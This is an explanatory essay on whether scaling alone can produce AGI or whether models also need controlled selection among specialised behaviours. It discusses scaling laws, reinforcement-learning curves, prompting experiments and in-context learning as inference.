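# Whether scaling alone leads to artificial general intelligence, or whether it also needs controlled switching between specialised behaviours

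## What scaling and mode switching mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Researchers have not agreed on how to build one. Many expect it to come from scaling, which means using larger models, more training data and more computing power. Others think large models already contain many specialised behaviours, or modes, and that the harder problem is getting the right one to run at the right moment. The two views overlap, and much of the dispute is about what people mean by "scaling", "mode" and "general".

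*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports how Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did on 907 mostly easy problems from school mathematics competitions. When told to answer immediately with only a number, the model solved 45.2% of them. One problem asks how many three-digit numbers read the same backwards and are multiples of 11. The answer is eight, but the model missed it even when the prompt repeated the question five times. When it could write out its reasoning first, the same model solved 90.6% of the set without any retraining.

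The history of prompting suggests that when a language model fails at a problem, it may have the skill but not use it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), showing a model worked solutions in the prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 16% to 47%. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helped on many problems, though it contains no mathematics and so cannot have taught the model any. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the effect to the way a language model writes, one word at a time, predicting each from the words before it. Once a reply opens with a promise to break the problem down, the most likely continuation is a step-by-step solution, and each small step is easy enough to predict without any reasoning.

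Writing out the steps also gives the model more computation before it answers. In the Opus 4.5 test, adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question raised the score from 45.2% to 51.0%, though the count gave no hint about method. Other failures look like a lack of skill. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models increasingly fail at arithmetic as the numbers grow, especially at multiplication. They often get the first digit of an answer right but the last digit wrong, although the last is easier to work out. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a team that overcame the multiplication problem with a different training technique. The team thinks more parameters and data alone would not have solved it. Working in steps does not guarantee a correct answer either. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in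 *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out, and average accuracy still fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares parameters to knobs that set the strength of the network's connections, and puts their number in the hundreds of billions. A model's size is its number of parameters. Text enters and leaves the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

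The first stage is pre-training. Developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, and training adjusts its parameters so that it predicts the next token better. The loss measures its prediction error. Training compute is the total arithmetic involved, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or performance from parameters, data or compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which only continues text.

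Everything after that is post-training. Developers may use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good examples. They may also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs and those that earn a reward become more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. In distillation, one model learns to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a capable teacher model. A reasoning model has learned in post-training to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

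A base model can be trained further in several ways. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers made a "Think" version for explicit reasoning, an "Instruct" version for conversation, and a third version by applying reinforcement learning directly to the same base, with no imitation stage.

People then use the model by giving it a prompt, the text it has to respond to. The model often runs inside a harness ("scaffolding" in the safety report), which is software that manages its context, its tools and repeated calls to it. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface and web access. When a product improves, the cause may therefore be the base model, post-training, the prompt or the harness, and supporters of the two views disagree about how much each contributes.

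### Three readings of "scaling alone"

The narrowest reading of "scaling" could be called text-only scaling, which means training a model to predict text with more parameters, data and compute. The early scaling laws described this process. It is the easiest reading to test as a route to AGI, since the test is just what a base model can do, and it is also the furthest from what companies now build.

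Full-pipeline scaling adds compute for reinforcement learning and for reasoning at the time of use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, advances for most of the past decade came largely from bigger training runs, but researchers have recently made more of their gains by letting models process information for longer and by training them to reason in explicit steps. People who say scaling has stalled may mean text-only scaling, and people who say it is going strong may mean the full pipeline, in which case both could be right. Transformer's article shifts between the two meanings. It describes scaling as making models bigger and feeding them the internet, but its example of success is models that carry out long tasks without oversight, which have had a great deal of post-training.

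The widest reading, general-method scaling, counts any general method that improves with compute as scaling. It comes from the "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, who argued in 2019 that computation has driven progress in AI more reliably than human knowledge built in by hand. *the case for artificial manifold intelligence* argues that a world of many specialised models would still fit this lesson. In Sutton's account, the researchers who lost had written their own understanding of chess positions or speech sounds into their programs, whereas a specialised model learns from a narrower set of data. Little evidence could count against so wide a reading, because almost any future success will have used a lot of compute.

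Bakshi (2026) argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that scaling by itself cannot produce AGI, but defines the scaling hypothesis loosely enough to allow for more than scaling alone. In that definition, more size, data and compute will approach general intelligence, "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements".

### Three strengths of the mode claim

A mode is a distinct way for a model to process input or respond, such as translating, guessing quickly or reasoning step by step. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that lists solved sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, and then asks for 68 minus 60. A model writes 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction.

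Mode selection is whatever determines which mode is active. It may be the prompt, the model's own computation or an outside program. Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, has a thinking mode that the user can turn on or off, and *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) notes that the model and its parameters are the same either way. Examples in the prompt can also select a mode. In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task from such examples without any change to its parameters, and part of it may be task recognition, which means working out which task the user wants, as distinct from being able to do it. Researchers can also intervene inside the model with a steering vector, a direction they add to its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to bring about a particular behaviour, such as checking an intermediate result.

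The mildest version of the mode view is that models contain distinct behaviours and that context selects among them. The examples above establish this, and few people on either side would object.

The explanation claim is stronger, namely that better selection accounts for much of recent progress. The closest research is *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added steering vectors to base models at moments chosen with the help of the matching reasoning model. This recovered most of the difference in mathematics scores between the two models when the reasoning model had been trained with reinforcement learning. It recovered little when the reasoning model came from distillation, and they conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms. The positive result therefore covers only reinforcement learning and mathematics,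 and they do not extend it to AI progress in general.

The strongest form of this view is the controller claim, which holds that AGI needs a means of controlled selection that scale will not supply. The closest published statement is a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*. It argues that the path to AGI runs through language models, which provide a necessary store of fast, intuitive patterns but lack a deliberate layer to select, constrain and bind those patterns. The controller claim adds that further training could never produce such a layer inside the model.

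The mode view has no founding text comparable to Sutton's essay for the widest reading of scaling. Anyone stating it has to piece it together from research on prompting, model internals, reasoning training and specialised systems, and most of the researchers involved were asking narrower questions.

With the readings apart, it becomes possible to see where the views collide.

| | Existence claim | Explanation claim | Controller claim |
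|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only scaling | Compatible | Conflict, unless larger base models also select better | Conflict |
| Full-pipeline scaling | Compatible | Compatible | Conflict |
| General-method scaling | Compatible | Compatible | Depends on whether the controller is learned or designed by hand |

The existence claim is compatible with both versions of the scaling view, since a bigger text predictor may hold more modes. The explanation claim is harder to reconcile with text-only scaling if the better selection came from post-training. It is compatible with scaling the full pipeline, where better selection would be one result of the compute used for reinforcement learning. A person can believe both that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has and that more of the same training will lead to AGI.

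The real disagreement is over the controller claim. If it is right, a laboratory could keep enlarging every stage of the pipeline and still lack something essential. Whether the claim also counts against general-method scaling depends on where the controller comes from. If people have to design it by hand, that is evidence against the bitter lesson. If a general learning method produces it, Sutton's side could fairly say the result supports its view, even though the mode side was right about what was missing.

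### How the definition of AGI shifts the answer

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, groups definitions of AGI by the kind of achievement they require. The paper tests against them all the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on a full cognitive profile or efficiency in learning, and it was undecided under the economic definition because there was too little evidence about labour. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the individual scores deserve little weight, but the split is clear from the definitions themselves.

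The definition of AGI as skilled-human performance on most cognitive tasks treats general intelligence as a set of skills. It is close to Google DeepMind's definition, quoted in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), of AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also treats general intelligence as a set of skills. It requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures ten abilities worth ten points each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The score for reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, a gain that could have come from full-pipeline scaling, better mode selection or both. The score for storing new long-term memories stayed at 0. It is not obvious that more text, or better selection among behaviours the model already has, would fill that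 gap.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic usefulness. Aguilera Briones summarises economic definitions as requiring a system, or a collection of systems, that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level and more cheaply. A collection of specialised systems with a hand-built switch between them would qualify. The claim that AGI needs a controller then matters much less, because engineers could build the controller rather than wait for scaling to produce it. Economic value can also fail to reflect generality. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a narrow system for protein folding could have a huge economic impact, while a generally intelligent one might cost too much to run.

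A third family of definitions follows the researcher François Chollet in measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. This definition poses a problem for both views. Scaling often improves skill by adding experience, which the measure discounts. A truly new task has no ready-made mode, so selecting among modes helps only if the system can combine old ones into something that works. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to calling even this "general", since Chollet himself grants that human cognition is general only in a limited sense. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. By that measure, a set of specialists that adapt quickly might do better than one model designed to cover everything.

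## The case that scale is enough

People who expect scaling to produce AGI cite a pattern in the history of AI and the curves that let laboratories estimate a large model's error before training it. They argue that a low enough error would require general intelligence.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern that has recurred in several fields. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps for a while, but progress levels off and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach that uses far more computation. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. Sutton attributes this to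 the falling cost of computation, which lets methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that cannot. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton's essay gives advice about research strategy and does not claim that any existing method will reach AGI. It only partly supports text prediction. Sutton wants systems that can make discoveries, and he objects to building in what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing learns many existing discoveries, though nobody enters them by hand. The essay applies more directly to mode switching, because it gives a reason to expect that a hand-designed switch would help at first but later perform worse than a learned one.

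The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a bolder claim a year later in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could translate, do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Gwern had expected the gains from size to fade at around 100 billion parameters and saw no sign of it. The essay's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that can grow, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which compute is necessary but researchers must also find the right algorithms, roughly one brain module at a time. If the strong version is right, any mechanism for choosing between behaviours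 should emerge in training, but under the weak version researchers may have to invent it separately.

Even Gwern did not expect text prediction to be enough. In the essay, Gwern calls GPT-3 a big part of the picture but not all of it, and imagines a far larger model, trained on video as well as text, at the centre of a reinforcement-learning agent that plans and practises thousands of tasks. A note from October 2025 in the essay calls that forecast roughly right. The best-known statement of the scaling hypothesis is therefore closer to full-pipeline scaling than to text-only scaling.

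AI companies still make similar claims. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still held the hypothesis he had in 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which was not specifically about language models. In April 2026 Meta wrote of its new model, Muse Spark, that capabilities should scale predictably, and that the company tracked this for pre-training, reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use. According to Fortune (2026), Meta also described a "scaling ladder", in which each generation of models validates the last before the company goes further. These companies have invested heavily in scaling, so their confidence is weak evidence that it will work.

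### The argument in four steps

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data. This needs no new ideas, except perhaps in hardware, so somebody will do it.
2. Loss may keep falling until it is close to the entropy of text, which is the unpredictability that remains once a model has found every pattern.
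3. A model that had found every pattern would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. Ability rises fast enough with compute to matter in practice.

The third step depends on how much knowledge goes into writing. A model that could write a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics would predict the next sentence of such a textbook better than one that could not. Similarly, predicting a debate between leading economists well means anticipating arguments that each would invent on the spot.

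Gwern's essay describes how this might happen during training, giving approximate errors in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers that to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 its text sounds human for a few sentences at a time. The human error is about 0.7 bits. To close the remaining gap, a model would have to keep track of who is alive in a story, know that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, and follow the schemes of a dozen dinner guests.

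Both writers thought this reasoning was sound but insufficient. Gwern compared it to proofs that some algorithm can solve every problem, given a computer bigger than the universe. A text predictor might likewise need more text than exists, or spend all its capacity on surface patterns. Gwern changed his mind because GPT-3 worked, not because of any further theory.

The fourth step is the disputed one. Developers can pay for ten times more compute if that is what a model needs to become noticeably more capable. But if it needs 10^100 times more, nobody would ever see the result, even if the first three steps were true. nostalgebraist accepted those three steps and rejected the fourth, partly because a larger model's better scores may reflect better guesses about which task the user wants.

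### What the loss formula predicts

The first step has the best evidence. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss follows a power law, so multiplying its size or compute by a fixed factor reduces the loss by a fixed proportion. *The Scaling Hypothesis* applies a formula of this kind to GPT-3: loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for a model with a thousand times as much compute. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much.

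Kaplan's team also advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They argued that Kaplan's team had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs look worse than they were. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on over four times as much text. It did better on a wide range of tasks and scored over 7 points higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Even with plain text prediction, a model's quality therefore depends on how compute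 is divided between size and data, as well as on the total.

The Chinchilla formula for the loss is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, so it represents the entropy of text. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third for its limited training. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, α and β to their experiments and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

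For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.0835 and the data penalty is 0.1632. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.937. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the penalties shrink to 0.0382 and 0.0856, and the predicted loss falls to 1.814. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so training the second model takes about a hundred times as much. The loss falls by 6%, though the part of it above E falls by half. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%.

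These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team had rounded the published constants too heavily, and their fitting software had stopped too early, as they later confirmed. The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

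| Constants | Lowest possible loss (E) | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.937 | 1.814 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

The new fit supports the advice to scale model size and data equally, but it affects the second step of the argument. The original formula predicts a loss for the larger model that is just below the lowest loss possible under the new fit. The two estimates of the entropy of text differ by about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would reduce the loss, so nobody can tell from these curves how close a model has come to the lowest possible loss.

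Predictions also get worse the further they extend beyond the compute used to fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their own results, so fits to small models gave a different forecast from fits to larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on models trained with more compute than those used to fit it, and the formula's errors grew as the gap widened. The formula's constants are also specific to one way of building and training models. Meta claimed in a technical blog post, reported by Fortune, that improvements to architecture, training and data let it match its previous model's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. That counts as a success under general-method scaling, though under the narrower readings much of the credit goes to the researchers who improved the method.

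### Why the loss does not reveal the abilities

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens are easy. Gwern gives the example of a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. One model always gets the pronoun right and another picks "he" or "she" at random. Any reader would notice the second model's mistakes, yet their losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character, because the choice affects only one letter in a sentence of about sixty.

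The fall of 0.123 in the Chinchilla example could likewise have different causes. The larger model might be slightly better at everything, or it might be no better on nineteen tokens out of twenty and give the correct answer about twelve times more probability on the twentieth. The formula fits both cases equally well. In the second case, mathematicians would notice a big change if the improved tokens were in the final lines of proofs, but not if they were in the names of minor footballers.

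Supporters of scaling find this encouraging. Gwern thinks the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, because by then a model has learned everything easy and can improve only by reasoning. A small drop in loss might then bring a large gain in ability. The same reasoning also supports sceptics, because if the important abilities are in those last fractions, reaching them could take far more compute than anyone will have. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers when GPT-3's abilities would appear, and answered "I don't know" to the question of what a larger model would learn. The loss curves support the first step of the argument, but the fourth needs evidence of what models can do.

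### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning and measure its success by the share of problems a model solves. DeepSeek used 100,000 hours of processor time to train its reasoning model R1-Zero this way, about 3.75% of the compute it had spent on pre-training. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from its reasoning model o1 to its successor, o3. A scaling law for this kind of training, though not for any laboratory's flagship model, had been public for four months when the Dwarkesh Podcast interviewer told Amodei that none was publicly known.

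Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly at Meta, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, the average share of correct answers:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R₀ is the initial pass rate, R_max the ceiling the pass rate approaches, C the reinforcement-learning compute, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and k the steepness of the curve. When k is about 2, as in some of the reported runs, training with ten times C_mid achieves 99% of the total gain. Increasing compute tenfold again would add less than 1% of that gain.

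The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the results stayed close to the prediction when the run continued to 100,000 hours. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A plateau in one training run therefore doesn't show that the whole approach has reached its limit, but more hours of the same run will not help, and someone has to find out what is holding it back.

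Khatri's team measured success on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. When they trained a model on mathematics and programming together, its results in each subject stayed close to the predicted curve. Their mathematics-trained model also improved on a separate competition, but they did not try to forecast performance in subjects outside the training data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made such forecasts in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and a second copy on mathematics with some programming. They fitted curves to each run, then trained both with nearly twice as much compute. The mathematics-only run kept gaining about the same amount from each doubling of compute, which cannot continue indefinitely because pass rates cannot exceed 100%. The mixed run's performance levelled off. The forecasts were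 accurate for mathematics but less so for programming and planning, so predictable progress in the training subject did not guarantee the same elsewhere.

Researchers often cannot find the ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which relates the two stages of training in one scaling law, the runs were too short to locate the plateau, so the researchers fitted only the part of the curve before it. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) offers a theory in which one kind of plateau is the resting point of the training process. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives a simpler explanation based on small-scale runs. By the time performance plateaus, training has reinforced nearly every success that the base model could produce, and little is left to amplify. If that also holds for large runs, reinforcement learning depends on pre-training to supply further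 abilities, and developers will have to scale the two together.

Compute at run time is harder to summarise in one curve, because a model can use it in different ways. It can reason for longer, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the competition test described earlier, or make many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p = 0.01, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, but when p = 0, more attempts don't help.

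Cheng and colleagues measured this on a reasoning task called BoxNet. Their base model solved 3.8% of the problems on one attempt and 34% within 1,024. If every problem had been equally hard, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The model must therefore have had almost no chance on most of the problems, and the curve flattens once it has solved the others. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the figures rose to 9.9% and 51%, so training can raise the whole curve. But the score for 1,024 attempts counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so in practice the user or the system still has to recognise a correct attempt among the wrong ones.

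### The answer to the mode view

Supporters of scaling argue that choosing the right behaviour is part of learning to predict text, not a separate problem. Training text includes translations, jokes, proofs and arguments, and a model that continues a proof as though it were a joke predicts badly, so training will improve its choice along with its other abilities. Gwern pictures a large network as a collection of "sub-models", some of which can write poetry and others of which can do arithmetic. Training favours whichever ones predict best, so no one has to design a switch. nostalgebraist goes further and argues that much of language modelling consists of working out which abilities not to show, since a model has to make a beginner's mistakes to continue a beginner's essay accurately.

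Reinforcement learning offers some evidence for this reply. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with sixteen attempts at each, and found that the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. They then built a mathematical model in which an AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Even when only the AI's choice of strategy improved and its skill at carrying out strategies stayed constant, the model closely approximated both curves that researchers fit to reinforcement learning, the S-shaped one and the one with steady gains per doubling. The derivation uses a single training problem and a fixed list of strategies, so it does not rule out that real models learn other things too. Still, it shows that a smooth scaling curve may reflect improving selection, in which case scaling and better mode selection would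 be the same process.

The selection may still be unreliable. Training on text rewards good average performance, and a wrong choice in a rare situation barely changes the average, just as Janelle's pronoun hardly affects the loss. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which may not be the most useful one. If a question looks like it came from a forum full of bad answers, a better predictor may give a more convincing bad answer.

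Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce correct answers rather than likely text, but the choices it teaches can carry over badly to other tasks. In the mathematical model of Cheng and colleagues, a trained system facing a new problem favours the strategies that worked on training problems with similar features. If none of those works, training has suppressed the ones that would have. Their experiments fit this account. After training on mathematics, the Qwen model solved more problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than the base model did on a single attempt, but fewer when each had 1,024 attempts. On many tasks outside mathematics, the same training data had opposite effects on Qwen and Google's Gemma.

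A supporter of scaling could reply that the training was too narrow. Some evidence supports this, since adding programming problems reversed the effect on one programming test when the researchers allowed many attempts. But if so, reliability depends on training tasks that cover whatever the system will meet, and a general intelligence should also cope with tasks its developers did not think of.

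A model could choose reliably between behaviours without controlling the choice. If it always translates when the prompt asks for a translation and always reasons when the prompt asks for reasons, it selects perfectly, but the user controls the selection. To control the selection itself, the model would have to notice partway through a task that its approach was failing and switch to another without being told. The scaling argument does not rule this out, because people change their minds in writing, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for recovering from a false start if it then reaches the right answer. But a model can earn the same reward by getting the answer right the first time, so training might not produce much skill at recovery.

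How Muse Spark reasons is partly learned and partly designed. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta penalised the model during reinforcement learning for using too many reasoning tokens, so it learned to use fewer. Meta chose to apply that penalty, and it also gave the product three reasoning modes, called instant, thinking and contemplating.

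## The case that choosing the right behaviour is central

A model trained on text by many kinds of writers learns many behaviours, and the context has to determine which one it uses. The argument for controlled switching starts from this fact, which supporters of scaling also rely on. When the model uses the wrong behaviour, it can fail at a task it is able to do. If many failures are of this kind, general competence depends on choosing the right behaviour at the right time as well as on having learned it.

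### Prompts that locate a task

OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that GPT-3 did better at most tasks when the prompt included solved examples. They called this "meta-learning", but nostalgebraist points out that their footnote left open whether the model learned a new task from the examples or recognised one from its training.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples in a prompt mostly help the model recognise the task. They tested this on French-to-English translation. A few sample sentences can't teach anyone French, so any help they give must come mainly from showing what the user wants. A clear prompt without examples should then work about as well. They compared OpenAI's prompt format with two of their own. One put the label "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" before the space for the answer. The other described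 a masterful translator who was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Examples | Smaller GPT-3 model (about 6.7 billion parameters) | Larger GPT-3 model (about 13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain labels | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
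| Plain labels | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain labels | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With the larger model, plain labels with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten examples. With the smaller model, they scored slightly below that format, and only the translator prompt beat it. Adding a single example to the plain labels lowered the score with both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that GPT-3 had treated the example as part of a continuing story rather than as a pattern to copy.

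In many of the failures with OpenAI's original prompt, the model wrote another French sentence, or blanks as if for a student to fill in, instead of translating. Reynolds and McDonell attribute this to the model predicting how any person might continue the text, as if it were a "superposition of authors". An instruction to translate, followed by a French sentence, could be the start of a longer French passage. A line break or quotation marks make that reading less likely, and the plain labels nearly rule it out.

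They therefore describe prompting as "task location", meaning that the prompt picks out a task the model has already learned. The evidence is thin, since they measured one task on two models and had to infer the models' sizes. Most of their reruns of OpenAI's tests also scored lower than OpenAI had reported, and OpenAI's result with 64 examples, 38.3 for the larger model, was higher than any of theirs. They predicted that most of the benefit of examples would disappear if they excluded answers in which GPT-3 had not tried to translate, but they did not check.

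One of their demonstrations also shows a limit of prompting. They defined f(x) as x times x, asked for f(f(3)), and added a sentence proposing to solve the problem in steps. GPT-3 wrote out steps but arrived at 27 instead of 81. The prompt had produced the intended behaviour, but the model was not good enough at the steps.

### Selection and skill in one formula

A short formula separates the two ways to fail:

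p(y|x) = Σ_m p(m|x) p(y|x,m)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and m is a mode. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. On the right, p(m|x) is the probability that the prompt puts the model into mode m, so it describes selection. The other factor, p(y|x,m), is the probability of answer y once the model is in that mode, so it describes skill if y is the correct answer. Σ adds up the products of these two factors over all the modes.

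The earlier prompt lists sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and then asks for 68 minus 60. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model subtracts 30% of the time, with 95% accuracy, and otherwise continues the pattern, which never leads it to write 8. Its chance of a correct answer is 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5%. Perfect arithmetic would raise that only to 30%, whereas choosing to subtract 90% of the time, with the same 95% accuracy, would raise it to 85.5%.

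In the formula, skill can just as easily be the limiting factor. If the model got only 5% of its subtractions right, perfect selection could not raise its score above 5%. A model could score 30% because it always subtracts but usually gets the answer wrong, or because it subtracts perfectly but seldom does so. An ordinary test score cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers need experiments that vary recognition and skill separately.

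Selection also continues while the model writes, because every word it produces becomes part of x. An early mistake in selection therefore tends to last. For example, a reply will probably continue as a translation if it opens with an English word, but stay in French if it opens with more French.

The formula follows from the rules of probability and holds for any way of dividing behaviour into modes, including arbitrary ones, so it is not evidence for the mode view. It is informative only if the modes correspond to something real, either in the text the model was trained on or in the model's computation.

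### In-context learning as inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) looks for the modes in the training text. In its idealised account, every document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that determines how words tend to follow one another. Biographies typically move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to work out the concept from the opening sentences. It can then use the same ability on a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", for which GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish".

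Their starting equation is the formula above, with the hidden concept as the mode:

p(output|prompt) = ∫ p(output|concept, prompt) p(concept|prompt) d(concept)

An integral replaces the sum because concepts may vary continuously. The selection factor is a concept's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability that it would produce the prompt. Each example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by roughly the same factor. If a wrong concept makes every example half as likely as the right concept does, and the two start with equal weight, ten examples reduce its relative weight to 1/1,024. Almost all the weight is then on one concept, which the model has in effect selected without any change to its parameters.

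Real prompts complicate this because they do not look like ordinary documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to another person's name, and such jumps could mislead a model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model's predictions still become as accurate as possible if each example gives more information about the right concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples help, even when the extra words are in the question rather than the answer.

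The proof assumes that the right concept is one of those behind the training text. To see what happens when it is not, the researchers trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When the training text had only one concept, extra examples made no difference. Random training text containing every possible pair of neighbouring tokens did not work either, so variety alone was not enough. The networks also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from training. They could choose among known concepts but could not learn a new one from examples, which would be a serious limit for an AGI. The researchers suggest that a model might partly get around this by recombining what it knows, for instance by applying a familiar operation such as copying to unfamiliar content.

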